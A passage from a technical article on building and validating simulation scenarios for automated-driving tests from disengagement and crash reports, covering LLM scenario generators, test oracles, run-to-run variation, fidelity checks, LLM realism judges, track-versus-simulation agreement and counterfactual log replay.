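| Python script | 80% | 90% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Structured list | 92.5% | 95% | 37.5% | 57.5% |

The few directly written files that ran showed a road on which nothing happened. In the other two rows, about a third of the reports led to files that ran but weren't usable, even with the judge. The judge helped most with files in which the cars appeared but never moved, a problem that a syntax check can't detect. It also tripled the time per report, to about three minutes. The two best results, 62.5 and 57.5 percent, differ by only two reports.

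Even the ratings need checking. One report describes a cyclist in Berlin who swerved around a delivery van parked in the bike lane and was apparently hit from behind by a truck. The scenario made from the structured list with the judge shows her running into the parked van instead. Jelačić and colleagues gave this scenario the highest rating and called it the most faithful of the six attempts, although the version made without the judge showed the truck hitting her.

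HASCO is designed to reconstruct accidents, so its output needs changes before it can be used to test driving software. The compiler for the structured list starts events at fixed clock times, which have to become distance triggers. The prompt for the Python script includes an instruction to script the timing "so contact always occurs". That is reasonable for reconstructing a crash, but every driver would fail a test in which contact always occurs.

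*ARISE* (Poddubnyy, Vozniak and colleagues, 2026) tests each Scenic program in CARLA and sends any error messages back to the model for repair, for up to ten rounds. With GPT-4o, 11 percent of the programs ran on the first attempt and 78 percent after repairs. An earlier system, ChatScene, reached 1.4 percent, although it ran with a non-default setting. In ARISE, 96 percent of programs for obstacles on a straight road ran, compared with 42 percent of those for lane changes, the category closest to a cut-in.

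### Runs that finish but mislead

A checker for the file format confirms that the file has the right structure, but it can't check whether the lane is the one the tester meant. With laneId="1" instead of "-1", the ego vehicle in the fragment would start in an oncoming lane, and the file would still be valid. ScenarioRunner also substitutes a default vehicle for any model name it doesn't recognize and ignores the dimensions in the file, so a bus in the report could become an ordinary car in the simulation without any error. Watching one run of each scenario from above takes a minute and catches most of these mistakes.

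An actor that never starts its maneuver is harder to notice, because the ego vehicle drives past without trouble and the run looks like a pass. ASAM's *7.6 Conditions and triggers* explains one common cause. A condition with a "rising" edge fires only when it changes from false to true, so it won't fire if it is already true at the first check. If a tester gives the cut-in trigger a rising edge but starts the cars 10 m apart, the gap is already below 12 m and the other car stays in its lane.

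The fragment avoids this by setting conditionEdge="none", so the condition fires whenever the gap is below 12 m. But the same mistake in the starting positions then causes a cut-in at 10 m, and the tester may not notice that the test has become harder. Either setting is safe only if the tester records the actual gap when the lane change begins.

Many official examples have a related weakness. They start an event when the condition "simulation time is greater than zero" changes from false to true. ASAM's *Clarify start time of simulation*, a request to fix the standard, says that most of these examples seem to work only if the simulator first checks the conditions at exactly time zero.

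ASAM's *6.4 Distances* also specifies that distances in OpenSCENARIO are never negative, so a car 10 m behind the ego vehicle meets the condition "less than 12 m", as does a car 10 m ahead. If a fast ego vehicle has already passed the other car when the event becomes active, the other car will "cut in" behind it. One of esmini's examples prevents this by adding a condition on the time gap, so that the trigger fires only when the other car is ahead.

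A test needs a third result besides pass and fail. TIER IV's simulator reports "error" when the scenario has a flaw, such as a syntax error, and "failure" when the driving system does something wrong. A tester can also mark a run as an error if the trigger never fired or fired at the wrong gap, and leave that run out of the pass rate.

Some runs end in a crash that no driver could have avoided. For a simple cut-in, the tester can identify these with the braking formula. The tester should apply it to the speeds and gap recorded when the lane change started, because they may differ from the planned ones. For more complicated events, the tester can use the careful reference driver from the previous section and set the scenario aside if that driver always crashes too.

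Like a recorded car, a scripted car on a fixed path behind the ego vehicle won't brake when the ego vehicle does. The tester can give the following car a simple driver model instead, such as the Intelligent Driver Model.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

OpenSCENARIO XML cannot express a verdict, according to ASAM's *Introduction* to the standard. The test oracle has to sit outside the file or use features of a particular simulator. ScenarioRunner has built-in checks for collisions, red lights, stop signs, driving in the wrong lane and driving on the sidewalk, among others. TIER IV's simulator lets the scenario end a run as a success or a failure, and it can read Autoware's state to check whether the vehicle reached its goal.

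A no-contact rule misses every close call, and it needs a record of who hit whom.

Time to collision detects close calls if the threshold suits the scenario. In the fragment, time to collision is 2.4 seconds when the lane change begins and falls by one second every second until the software brakes. A limit of 2 seconds worked for the gentler cut-in with a 24 m gap. Here, software that took longer than 0.4 seconds to react would fail, even if it braked smoothly and kept a safe distance. The tester should calculate the time to collision that a good response would achieve before choosing the limit.

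Traffic rules are useful oracles when the law is precise, and a rule such as stopping at a red light is easy to check. A ban on crossing the center line is also easy to check, but it may be the wrong oracle when a parked van blocks the lane, because a vehicle that obeys it cannot get past.

An oracle for harsh braking can conflict with one for collisions. California's reporting rules treat braking above 5 m/s² as notable, but avoiding a collision in the cut-in with the ego vehicle at 20 m/s takes 7.1 m/s², so software that stayed within the 5 m/s² limit would crash. It makes more sense to compare the braking with what the situation required, and to fail software that brakes at 6 m/s² when 1.3 m/s² would be enough.

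"The driver took over" can't serve as an oracle, even though it is the one outcome that every disengagement report records, because the simulation has no test driver. A tester could add a simulated driver that takes over under certain conditions, but those conditions would then be the real oracle, and the tester would still have to choose them. The original takeover also doesn't show that the software was wrong. Six of the interventions near Munich, for example, were over-cautious, so a new version might be right to do exactly what the old one did.

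The tester can base the oracle on the reason for the takeover, such as a vehicle too close to the lane boundary. If the report gives no reason, the tester has to invent the oracle and should label it "invented".

### Txt2Sce from report to result

*Txt2Sce* covers every step from text to test results, so it shows how much the oracle matters. The researchers started with 387 California collision reports and used a keyword search to remove rear-end crashes, leaving 180. A DeepSeek language model extracted the number and type of other road users, their positions relative to the automated vehicle, and their actions as a sequence drawn from 13 basic maneuvers. The researchers then grouped similar reports and dropped the simplest, leaving 33 "seed" scenarios.

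The model got the number and type of road users right about 97 percent of the time, their positions 88 percent and their actions 90 percent. The researchers corrected these errors by hand before they generated the files. All 33 files ran in CARLA, and 31 matched their reports. The remaining two had timing errors in the other vehicles' movements. This result therefore measures how well the program writes a scenario from correct facts, and the full process would do worse if it started from a raw report without corrections.

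Txt2Sce then varied the seeds by adding one element at a time, such as rain, a second vehicle, a traffic signal or an obstacle, which produced 4,373 variants. A developer can compare a scenario with the one it came from and see which addition caused a problem. After removing near-duplicates, Txt2Sce ran the remaining 1,832 scenarios on Autoware.ai, an older generation of Autoware than the one in the Munich van.

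Txt2Sce varies its scenarios partly by changing vehicles' dimensions and their limits on speed and braking. It runs the files with ScenarioRunner, which ignores those entries, according to its documentation. Unless the researchers modified ScenarioRunner, these changes would have had no effect in the simulation.

They counted 1,788 unexpected behaviors:

| Behavior | Count |
|---|---|
| Jerky or abrupt motion | 1,143 |
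| Failure to reach the goal properly | 223 |
| Failure to start | 185 |
| Collision | 179 |
| Wrong response to a signal or obstacle | 58 |

Only the first two categories can overlap, so between 1,565 and 1,788 of the 1,832 runs (85 to 98 percent) had at least one unexpected behavior. An oracle that flags this many runs doesn't help a developer choose what to fix.

Txt2Sce's published smoothness limits explain much of this, because they count ordinary good driving as a fault. The oracle flags motion when the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), averaged over a second, exceeds 0.9 m/s³, or when the car turns faster than 10 degrees per second. To avoid the easy cut-in, the ego vehicle has to brake at 1.3 m/s². If it takes a second to reach that level, its average jerk is 1.3 m/s³ and the oracle flags it. A car that takes a corner with a 15 m radius at 6 m/s turns at 23 degrees per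 second, more than twice the limit.

The collision count is also uncertain. Txt2Sce records a collision when the jerk, measured over 5 to 15 milliseconds, exceeds 300 m/s³ in either direction, without checking whether two vehicles touched. Over 10 milliseconds, this threshold is a change in acceleration of only 3 m/s². Simulated brakes can respond almost instantly, so a hard stop might be counted as a collision, and a light scrape along a cyclist might be missed. ScenarioRunner can detect contact directly, which would have settled the question, but the researchers don't report comparing their detector with it.

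The paper gives no baseline, on the grounds that no other method turned text reports into OpenSCENARIO files. But a baseline doesn't have to use reports. Random traffic on the same roads would show whether the crash reports contributed anything, as it did for SoVAR. Driving the same routes with no other traffic would show how many of the 1,143 smoothness problems Autoware has even on an empty road.

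Without such comparisons, some of the study's patterns are hard to interpret. For example, 74 percent of the collisions happened in rain or fog, but if the runs were evenly split among sun, rain and fog, 67 percent would be expected there even if weather had no effect. The finding on the number of vehicles is stronger, since scenarios with two other vehicles produced 62.5 percent of the collisions although they were only about half as common as scenarios with one.

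The most convincing results are the defects that the researchers traced to Autoware's code or reproduced separately. In one, the whole-route planner and the planner for the next few seconds produced conflicting paths, and the vehicle never started. In another, the software steered sharply while accelerating on a wet road, so the front wheels slipped and the car did not move. Developers can confirm and fix such faults even if the scenario only loosely resembles the original crash.

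### Different results from identical runs

Txt2Sce describes one fault that appeared only intermittently. Autoware's control programs sometimes started before the destination had arrived, and then waited forever. This depended on how long the other parts took to load, which was longer in complex scenarios. The car could therefore have driven normally in one run of a scenario and failed to start in the next, until the researchers changed the startup files to enforce the right order.

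Variation can also come from the scenario. In the 2020 edition of OpenSCENARIO, ASAM specifies that a vehicle without a route picks a road at random at a junction. The esmini guide recommends assigning routes for this reason. Scenic programs are designed to draw new values on each run, so repeating a run requires its recorded random seed.

When a scenario's result varies between runs, an unchanged driving system can appear to have improved. Suppose timing alone makes a scenario fail in half of its runs. A tester who runs the old and new software versions once each will see a failure followed by a pass a quarter of the time, even if the versions are identical. Repeating the runs helps, but ruling out rare failures takes many repetitions. Twenty passes in a row are still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14 percent.

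The tester can make the simulator wait at each step until the driving software has finished calculating. This makes the results far more repeatable, but it also hides faults caused by slow computation, which matter on the road because traffic keeps moving while the software calculates. A sensible compromise is to debug the scenario in this mode, then run each version at least 20 times at normal speed and compare the failure rates.

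## Checking the scenario against the event

A scenario can run without errors and produce the same verdict twenty times in a row, yet still show something that never happened. One example is Jelačić and colleagues' scenario in which a cyclist rides into a parked van. To claim that a result applies to the reported event, a tester has to compare the scenario with the event, and the two can match in one respect but not in another.

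### Four kinds of fidelity

| Kind | What has to match | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Who did what, in what order | Extraction gives an action to the wrong road user, or the form has no term for it |
| Motion | Speeds, gaps and timing | The narrative has no numbers, so somebody invents them |
| Sensing | What the cameras and lidar (laser scanners that measure distance) would have picked up | The simulator draws a cleaner scene or a different vehicle, or skips the sensors |
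| Cause | Whether the fault behind the takeover can occur in the simulation at all | The test leaves out the component that failed, or the condition that made it fail |

The cut-in at 20 m/s matches the narrative, which describes a car cutting in, but the car's motion in the scenario is invented. If the simulator substitutes a default car for a bus, the order of events stays the same, but the sensors detect the wrong object.

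With a one-line disengagement narrative, a tester can check only that the scenario follows the events described. The vehicle's recordings also let the tester check the motion and, if they include raw sensor data, much of what the vehicle sensed. The cause is the hardest to match because the fault belongs to one version of one company's software. An outsider who runs the scenario on Autoware learns how Autoware handles the situation, but Autoware may well not have the fault that made the driver take over.

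### Why a planner-only simulation hides a missed detection

A planner-only simulation leaves out perception, the step that normally gives the planner its list of objects. The simulator already has the exact position of every car, so it passes these positions directly to the planner and saves the computation needed to generate images.

Suppose that in the cut-in at 20 m/s, the real perception software missed the other car for half a second because of low sun. The planner would have needed its usual 0.5 s to react, so a second would have passed before the vehicle braked. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the 12 m gap would have shrunk to 2 m, and avoiding contact would have required braking at 25 m/s², which no ordinary car can reach. The test driver saw the car at once and took over. In the planner-only simulation, the object list includes the other car from the start, so the planner reacts after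 0.5 s and avoids contact by braking at 7.1 m/s².

The old software therefore passes a test built from its own failure, however often the tester repeats it. The new version also passes, whether or not anybody fixed the detector. Running the old version first is normally a good way to spot a needless takeover, but here it would wrongly suggest that the driver didn't need to take over.

Faults in perception, hardware or localization caused more than half of the takeovers near Munich. A planner-only simulation can't reproduce these takeovers unless the tester adds the fault by hand. Without the fault, they would look like over-cautious takeovers.

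The tester can add the fault by deleting the other car from the object list for half a second. This shows whether the new planner handles a late detection, but not whether the new perception software still detects the car late.

Simulating the cameras and lidar puts perception back into the test, but the simulated sun must then dazzle the camera as the real one did, or the test may miss a real fault. A detector may also miss a car only because of how the simulator draws it, and send engineers after a fault that exists only in the simulator. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call these two errors false confidence and false alarms in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies.

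Exact detections are still acceptable for some purposes. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating program, permits them in its virtual tests within a specified procedure, though Lambertenghi and colleagues note that passing doesn't show that perception is robust. End-to-end systems, which learn to turn images more or less directly into driving commands, may have no object list to replace, so testing them usually requires simulated or recorded images.

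### Comparing the scenario with the report

The usual way to check a scenario is to compare it field by field with a form that a person filled in, as Safa and colleagues did. This catches errors such as a reversed heading or a wrong lane count. But their form has no fields for speeds or distances, so a scenario can get a perfect score even if both are wrong. If the report leaves out a pedestrian, the form will too, so the comparison won't catch the omission.

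Salsabil and Elbaum check the simulated run instead of the form. Their software accepts a reconstructed crash if it meets three conditions:

- The cars collide within 5 m of the reported location.
- The point of impact on each car is within two clock positions of the reported one, where 12 is the front and 6 the rear.
- Each car's path matches the reported direction: straight on, left turn or right turn.

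The tolerances allow for last-second swerves that nobody recorded. They are wide, since allowing two clock positions either way accepts five of the twelve positions. For a car hit squarely on the front, a blow to the side near either front corner would also count. The location check is weaker than it looks because the software sends both cars to the reported crash site, so a collision there mainly confirms that they arrived at the same time.

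The first two conditions can't be applied to a disengagement with no collision, and a car that cuts in would probably count as going straight. A tester can write substitute conditions from the narrative, such as requiring that the other car start in a neighboring lane and end up in the ego vehicle's lane, ahead of it. Checking the 12 m gap can't be a substitute, because the tester invented that figure.

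### Ratings by people

People can judge whether a whole scene resembles a report, including details that forms have no field for. Safa and colleagues had two assessors rate 20 representative samples of the variations they generated on a four-point scale from "match" to "no match". For two of the road layouts, more than 80 percent of the ratings were "match".

Such percentages mean little without a measure of how far the raters agree, and Safa and colleagues report none with these ratings. The usual measure for categories is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

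κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance. If two raters each reject 2 of 20 scenarios, with no overlap, they agree on 16 of the 20, or 80 percent. Two raters who each accepted 90 percent at random would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is −0.11, slightly worse than chance. The raters' agreement looks high only because both accept nearly everything, and they disagree about every scenario that either rejected.

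Raters can also disagree about a scenario. *Text2Scenario* (2025) presents a system that writes scenarios from text descriptions. People rated 23 of its 368 generated scenarios for faithfulness to the description and for "driving rationality", and the average scores were 0.97 and 0.95. The intraclass correlation for rationality, the share of variation in scores that comes from the scenarios and not from the raters, was 0.76. The paper attributes the disagreement to the raters' different driving experience.

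Rationality is also the wrong criterion for judging a scenario built from a disengagement report. A child riding a scooter in a circle on the road isn't behaving rationally, and a rater who marked the scenario down for that would be penalizing it for reproducing the strangest part of a real event.

Raters are poor at judging motion. The cut-ins at 20 and 23 m/s would look almost the same in a video, although braking could just prevent a collision in the first and could not in the second. Nobody can tell by watching a rendered scene what a neural network would detect in it.

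### Trajectory error

If a recording exists, the tester can compare each road user's recorded position at each moment with its simulated position. A simple measure of the difference is the average distance between the two.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, made this comparison with a real car on a test track. They fed the values measured in four of their track runs back into the simulator and simulated each run five times. They used the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst mismatch in position or timing, so being 1 m off at a single point and being 1 s late throughout both count as 1. They also used dynamic time warping, which can stretch time to line up two paths and then averages the remaining difference.

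| | Track against simulation | Simulation against its own repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Worst mismatch | 5.1 to 10.9 | 1.1 to 3.7 |
| Average mismatch | 0.9 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The second column shows how much repeats of the same simulation differed. They differed because the driving software didn't behave identically each time, and this variation limits how closely any simulator can match a recording. The average mismatch with the track was still about three to six times larger than the variation. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator misrepresented the effect of a slight uphill slope.

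A small average error can still change the test result. If the recorded gap in the cut-in was 12 m and the simulated one is 11 m, the braking needed rises from 7.1 to 8.3 m/s², and a car that can brake at up to 8 m/s² crashes in the simulation. The same 1 m error in the position of a car 80 m ahead would not affect the result. Testers should therefore measure the error in the quantities that determine the result, which in this case are the gap and closing speed when the lane change begins.

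Only the other road users should match the recording, and only until the ego vehicle's behavior starts to affect them. New software is supposed to drive differently, so the ego vehicle's path should depart from the recording.

### Language models as judges of realism

Human ratings are slow, and several groups have tried replacing them with a language model. The results depend heavily on whether the model has something to compare the scenario with.

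*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gave judge models the correct answers to questions about driving videos and had them grade other models' answers by comparing the two texts. On a sample of 100 responses, the best judge, DeepSeek-V3, agreed almost perfectly with people (kappa 0.96).

A model asked only whether a scenario is realistic has no event to compare it with. In *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how models make this judgment, using scenarios from DeepScenario, a public collection generated by search software in a simulator. Their tool changes one value slightly (for example, a vehicle's position by 1 percent), describes the scene in words and asks a model several times whether it is realistic. Mistral Small 3.2 gave the expected answer 74 percent of the time, Llama 4 Maverick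 80 percent and GPT-5 61 percent.

Wu and colleagues treat every scenario in the collection as realistic, including the altered ones, so a model that always answered "realistic" would have scored 100 percent. GPT-5's low score may reflect poor judgment, or GPT-5 may have correctly rejected unrealistic scenes. The models' consistency also varied with the setting. On a scale from −5 to 20, GPT-5 scored 16.9 on one road and 7.2 on another.

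Model judges can rank methods in the same order but give very different collision rates. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025), a system that edits driving scenes on instruction, used three models to judge collision rates for three methods. All three produced the same ranking, but for the best method, the collision rate was 0.6 percent according to GPT-4o, 2.0 percent according to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.2 percent according to Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer can use such judges to choose between methods but not to state a collision rate, which can be calculated from a simulator's exact count of collisions.

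Newer models will probably judge better, but they still won't have direct evidence of what happened on the road. A better use is to give the model the original narrative and a log of the simulated run and ask it to list every contradiction. This checks the run only against the narrative. A person should still read the result, since the judge in Jelačić and colleagues' system accepted a run in which the cyclist hit the van.

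### "Synthetic vs. Real"

In *Synthetic vs. Real* (2025), Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi tested the assumption that Wu and colleagues make. They define realism as the similarity of a set of synthetic scenarios to a set of real ones, and they measure it in two ways. The first compares how often each attribute, such as rain, occurs in the two sets. The second measures the distance from each synthetic scenario to the real ones.

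The real set came from California's collision reports. Of the 603 filed by June 2023, 282 remained after excluding scans that were hard to read and crashes in which a human was driving. The synthetic set was 1,049 collisions from DeepScenario, in which Baidu's Apollo system drove on a simulated map of San Francisco. Only five attributes could be extracted from both sets: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and collision type.

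| | California, 282 collisions | DeepScenario, 1,049 collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 86.5% | 50.8% |
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Daylight | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Rear-end collision | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

The distributions clearly differ. Much of the difference arises because DeepScenario was designed to explore rain and clear weather, and day and night, equally often. Collisions were split almost evenly between day and night, so the researchers wondered whether simulated darkness affected the sensors as real darkness would.

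The California figures don't show that rain is safe either. It rained on 18.6 percent of days in San Francisco in 2023, and only 5 percent of the collisions happened in rain, but the companies may have tested less on rainy days. Nobody outside the companies knows how many miles they drove in each condition.

To measure the distance between scenarios, the researchers converted each one into 32 zeros and ones, with a single 1 for the value of each attribute. They compressed these to six numbers that kept 96 percent of the variation and removed duplicates, which left 40 real scenarios and 24 synthetic ones. They then calculated straight-line distances. Seventeen of the synthetic scenarios exactly matched a real one. On average, a synthetic scenario was 0.17 from the nearest real one, while a real scenario was 0.68 from the nearest other real one. The researchers concluded that DeepScenario's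 collisions were similar to California's, despite their different distributions.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. DeepScenario had two kinds of weather, two kinds of lighting and six types of collision, and its other two attributes were either fixed or determined by the weather. The 24 scenarios are therefore all the possible combinations (2 × 2 × 6), and the result shows that California had already recorded 17 of them.

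Removing duplicates also biased the comparison. Any two remaining real scenarios differ in at least one attribute, so they are at least √2 (about 1.41) apart before compression. A synthetic scenario can be an exact copy of a real one, at distance zero from it. The synthetic scenarios were therefore almost certain to appear closer to the real ones than the real ones are to each other.

The coding ignores speeds, distances and maneuvers, so a gentle bump in a queue and a rear-end crash at 60 mph in the same weather and light count as "identical". Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi acknowledge this limit, along with the small samples and the different driving systems and roads behind the two sets. California's forms record how each vehicle was moving, but the developer of DeepScenario's simulator had stopped supporting it, so the researchers couldn't replay the scenarios to get comparable data. They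 had only six snapshots of each scenario, half a second apart, and had to assign the collision type by eye in 234 cases.

They also interviewed DeepScenario's first author, Chengjie Lu, who confirmed that the simulator was visibly unrealistic in places. For instance, a vehicle could fly into the air after a collision. Lu also co-authored the tool that uses DeepScenario as its standard of realism.

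Both measures compare whole sets, so neither score would change if a tester converted 30 reports and then mixed up which scenario belonged to which report. The measures can show that a test suite has too few night scenes, but not that any scenario matches its event.

### Whether simulated verdicts hold on a test track

Running the same test in simulation and with a real car checks whether the simulated verdict is correct. Fremont and colleagues did this in 2020 with a Lincoln sedan running Apollo 3.5 at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian dummy crossed, hesitated and went on. The researchers built a digital copy of the site and simulated 1,294 versions of the test, varying when the pedestrian started, how far it walked before hesitating and how long it hesitated. About 2 percent of the simulated runs were unsafe, meaning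 the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of the car's center.

The researchers ran seven versions of the scenario on the track, 23 times in total. In simulation, two of these had been unsafe, three marginally safe and two comfortably safe.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Safe in simulation | 1 run | 14 runs |

On the track, the car behaved unsafely in 62.5 percent of the runs labeled unsafe in simulation and safely in 93.3 percent of those labeled safe. Simulation was clearly useful for finding dangerous cases. However, the 62.5 percent figure comes from only eight runs, and even if they were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 90 percent. The one run wrongly labeled safe, which used a marginally safe version of the scenario, was a serious error because the pedestrian came within 1.9 m of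 the car's center on the track, compared with 5.9 m in simulation.

Repeated track runs also differed widely, with the closest distance in one version ranging from 3.4 to 14.4 m. The equipment may explain part of this. The dummy's platform couldn't start at a set distance from the car, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. A car that pulled away a little slower therefore met the pedestrian at a different point, as with the clock trigger in the cut-in.

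A simulation and a track test can both show that a scenario is unsafe, but for different reasons. The only collision on the track happened because Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another track run of the same version, Apollo detected the pedestrian but kept switching between yielding and going first. This version had also been unsafe in simulation, but the researchers diagnosed causes only for the track runs, so it isn't clear whether the simulated runs failed in either of these ways.

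Few studies report results in this form. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 96 compared driving behavior or trajectories, 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. The reviewers call for new sets of paired simulated and physical runs with the full table of agreements and disagreements, including cases close to the pass/fail threshold.

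Track tests take too much staff time to run for every scenario. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day of setup and another half day for about 25 runs. The best scenarios to test on the track are those near the threshold, such as the cut-in at 20 m/s, where a small error in the simulator could change the result. The same error probably wouldn't change the result at 15 m/s, where the car passes comfortably.

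### Copying an event or exploring situations like it

A test can be useful without copying the event. If new software crashes when a car cuts in 12 m ahead, it has a problem, whether or not the car in the report was 12 m ahead. But that result doesn't show that the scenario matches the event. *CrashAgent* (2025), a system that builds scenarios from crash reports, reconstructs a crash in which a car hit a deer, then generates hypothetical scenes with more vehicles. It can also change the ego vehicle's behavior so that a collision doesn't happen. Only the reconstruction is meant to describe what happened.

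| | Reproducing the event | Exploring situations like it |
|---|---|---|
| Story | The same road users and actions, in the same order | The same type of encounter |
| Motion | Measured values, or narrow ranges | Ranges that vehicles and traffic make possible |
| Sensing | The same view, light and objects | Enough for the component under test |
| Cause | The old version fails in the same way | Not needed, but each failure must be traced to the software and not the simulator |

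Only the left-hand column supports a claim such as "we fixed the fault that caused this takeover". Making that claim requires the old software and, in practice, the recordings, so an outsider who has only the public report can't make it.

Exploration needs less fidelity to find faults than to rule them out. Engineers can investigate a failed run to find the reason, as Txt2Sce did with Autoware's startup fault. A passing run leaves them no failure to trace, and the software may have passed only because the simulation left out whatever would have caused trouble.

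The fidelity a scenario needs therefore depends on which part of the software it tests. For the child on the scooter, testing the planner takes little more than a small, slow object circling on the road. Testing whether the system recognizes the child takes a model of the child and scooter that looks right to the cameras and lidar, and a standard walking figure sliding in a circle isn't good enough.

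## Using recordings in place of the narrative

The company that ran the test can work from the vehicle's recording of the event instead of a one-sentence narrative. A log typically contains the camera and lidar data, the objects the software detected, the path it planned, and the driver's steering and braking, all with timestamps. For the cut-in, the company can read the gap, both speeds and the time of the takeover from the log, so it has measurements for most of the values that an outsider has to label "invented". After the takeover, though, the log records only what the test driver did, and the company still has to work out what the software would have done.

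### Replaying the log

In the simplest kind of log replay, engineers feed the recorded sensor data to a new software version and look at what it detects and plans. Nothing in the recording responds to the software's commands, but this method is still the best check for a missed detection. In the earlier example, where low sun hid the other car for half a second, the recorded images contain the real glare.

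*Online to Offline* (2020), from the self-driving company Aurora, describes such tests. Specialists watched footage of an event, such as a cyclist passing the vehicle, and labeled each object's type and speed. Engineers then scored new perception software against the labels. They also compared the software's planned path with the one the human driver took, which is a weaker test because the driver's path is seldom the only safe one.

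To test whether the vehicle would have crashed, the simulator has to move it off its recorded path. The recorded road users don't react to this change, as in any playback, and the sensor data still show the scene from the vehicle's recorded positions.

### Continuing without the test driver

Counterfactual simulation removes the takeover and lets the software keep driving. The best-known account is *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), which applies the method in four steps to a year of Waymo's disengagements.

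1. Start the simulated vehicle with the position, speed and acceleration it had just before the takeover, give the software the recorded sensor data, and let it drive for a few seconds.
2. Check whether the vehicle's simulated position ever overlaps the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, replace that road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have responded, and check again.
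4. If the two still touch, estimate how severe the impact would have been.

Schwall and colleagues ran the software version that was driving when each disengagement happened. They thought using the newest version could be misleading, because it already incorporated lessons from the same disengagements. Any developer that keeps old events as tests has this problem. If a new version passes them, the known faults have probably been fixed, but the pass rate doesn't show how the software will handle events the engineers have never seen.

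The data covered 6.1 million miles with test drivers around Phoenix in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles. More than 99.9 percent of the disengagements led to no contact when simulated. The remaining disengagements, together with the real collisions and minor contacts, made up 47 events.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (one vehicle crosses or turns into the other's path) | 1 | 14 |
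| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

A test driver can brake for a car that turns across the road but can do little about being hit from behind, which probably explains most of the difference between the columns. A test suite built only from collision reports will therefore mostly lack the crossing and merging conflicts that test drivers prevented. Five of the eight most severe events, those with a real or expected airbag deployment, happened only in simulation.

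### Road users that react

Schwall and colleagues explain the third step with an example. The software slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, and the test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes speed. The car behind never had to slow down, so if the simulated vehicle keeps braking, the recorded car drives into it.

With some illustrative numbers, suppose both cars travel at 12 m/s, 10 m apart, and the software brakes to a stop at 3 m/s². The recorded follower hits the ego vehicle after 2.6 seconds. A real driver would have braked too, and how hard depends on the reaction time:

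| Follower's reaction time | Braking needed to avoid contact |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.1 m/s² |
| 1 s | 3.3 m/s² |
| 2 s | 7.5 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 48 m/s² (impossible) |

The software does the same thing in every row, but the result changes from harmless to a certain crash. Waymo's model of human responses produced a single response for each situation. Schwall and colleagues chose this for simplicity and acknowledged that real response times vary. A developer can learn more from the simulation by running several reaction times and reporting the one at which contact begins.

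Sometimes the modeler has to guess a person's state of mind. In one of Waymo's events, a car came the wrong way down the lane at night. Schwall and colleagues assumed that its driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have swerved, so in the simulation the car hit the stopped Waymo vehicle at 29 mph. An alert driver might have avoided the collision.

Many simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model for traffic. Its basic form has no reaction delay, so a following car behaves roughly as in the top row of the table. Software that brakes hard for a shadow will then look harmless, because the car behind always stops in time.

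*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran four driving systems through the same scenes with replayed traffic and with reactive traffic, in which each car follows its recorded path until something blocks it and then brakes according to the Intelligent Driver Model. Of 656 pairs of runs, 195 had a collision that wasn't the ego vehicle's fault with replayed traffic, and 9 did with reactive traffic. Nearly all the replay collisions were rear-end. Collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault rose from 113 with replayed traffic to 139 with reactive traffic, which could be chance. Li and colleagues have not tested whether their reactive traffic behaves like real traffic, so the count of 9 may be too low.

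Neural networks trained on recorded driving can give more varied responses, but they are hard to evaluate. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReactSim-Bench* that a popular benchmark lets the network control the ego vehicle as well as all the other traffic. A network can therefore score well without responding to a vehicle it doesn't control. Their benchmark has 2,636 scenarios in which the ego vehicle departs from the recording. Replayed traffic hit the ego vehicle in 83 percent of them, but the researchers picked scenarios that would cause conflicts, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often this happens in replay generally.

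Training can also make simulated drivers too cautious. During training, Baidu's *Apollo World* (2026) heavily penalizes road users for colliding. At run time, it rejects any predicted movement that would cause a collision and tries to substitute a safer one, though developers can switch this check off or ask for more aggressive behavior. With the check on, the car that cut in might wait instead, and the event the developer wanted to test would disappear. It is more reliable to keep that car on its recorded path until it has finished cutting in, and let only the others react.

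The choice of traffic model can change which software looks better. According to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), Hagedorn and colleagues found in 2025 that planning software looked better in traffic simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model than in learned traffic, and that the ranking of planners shifted. The paper adds that scores based on closeness to the recorded human drive are biased against software that doesn't imitate people. Li and colleagues, comparing replay with reactive traffic, found no change in ranking. A developer choosing between two versions should probably test them in both kinds of traffic and be suspicious of the result if the winner changes.

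### Fatal crashes rebuilt from police files

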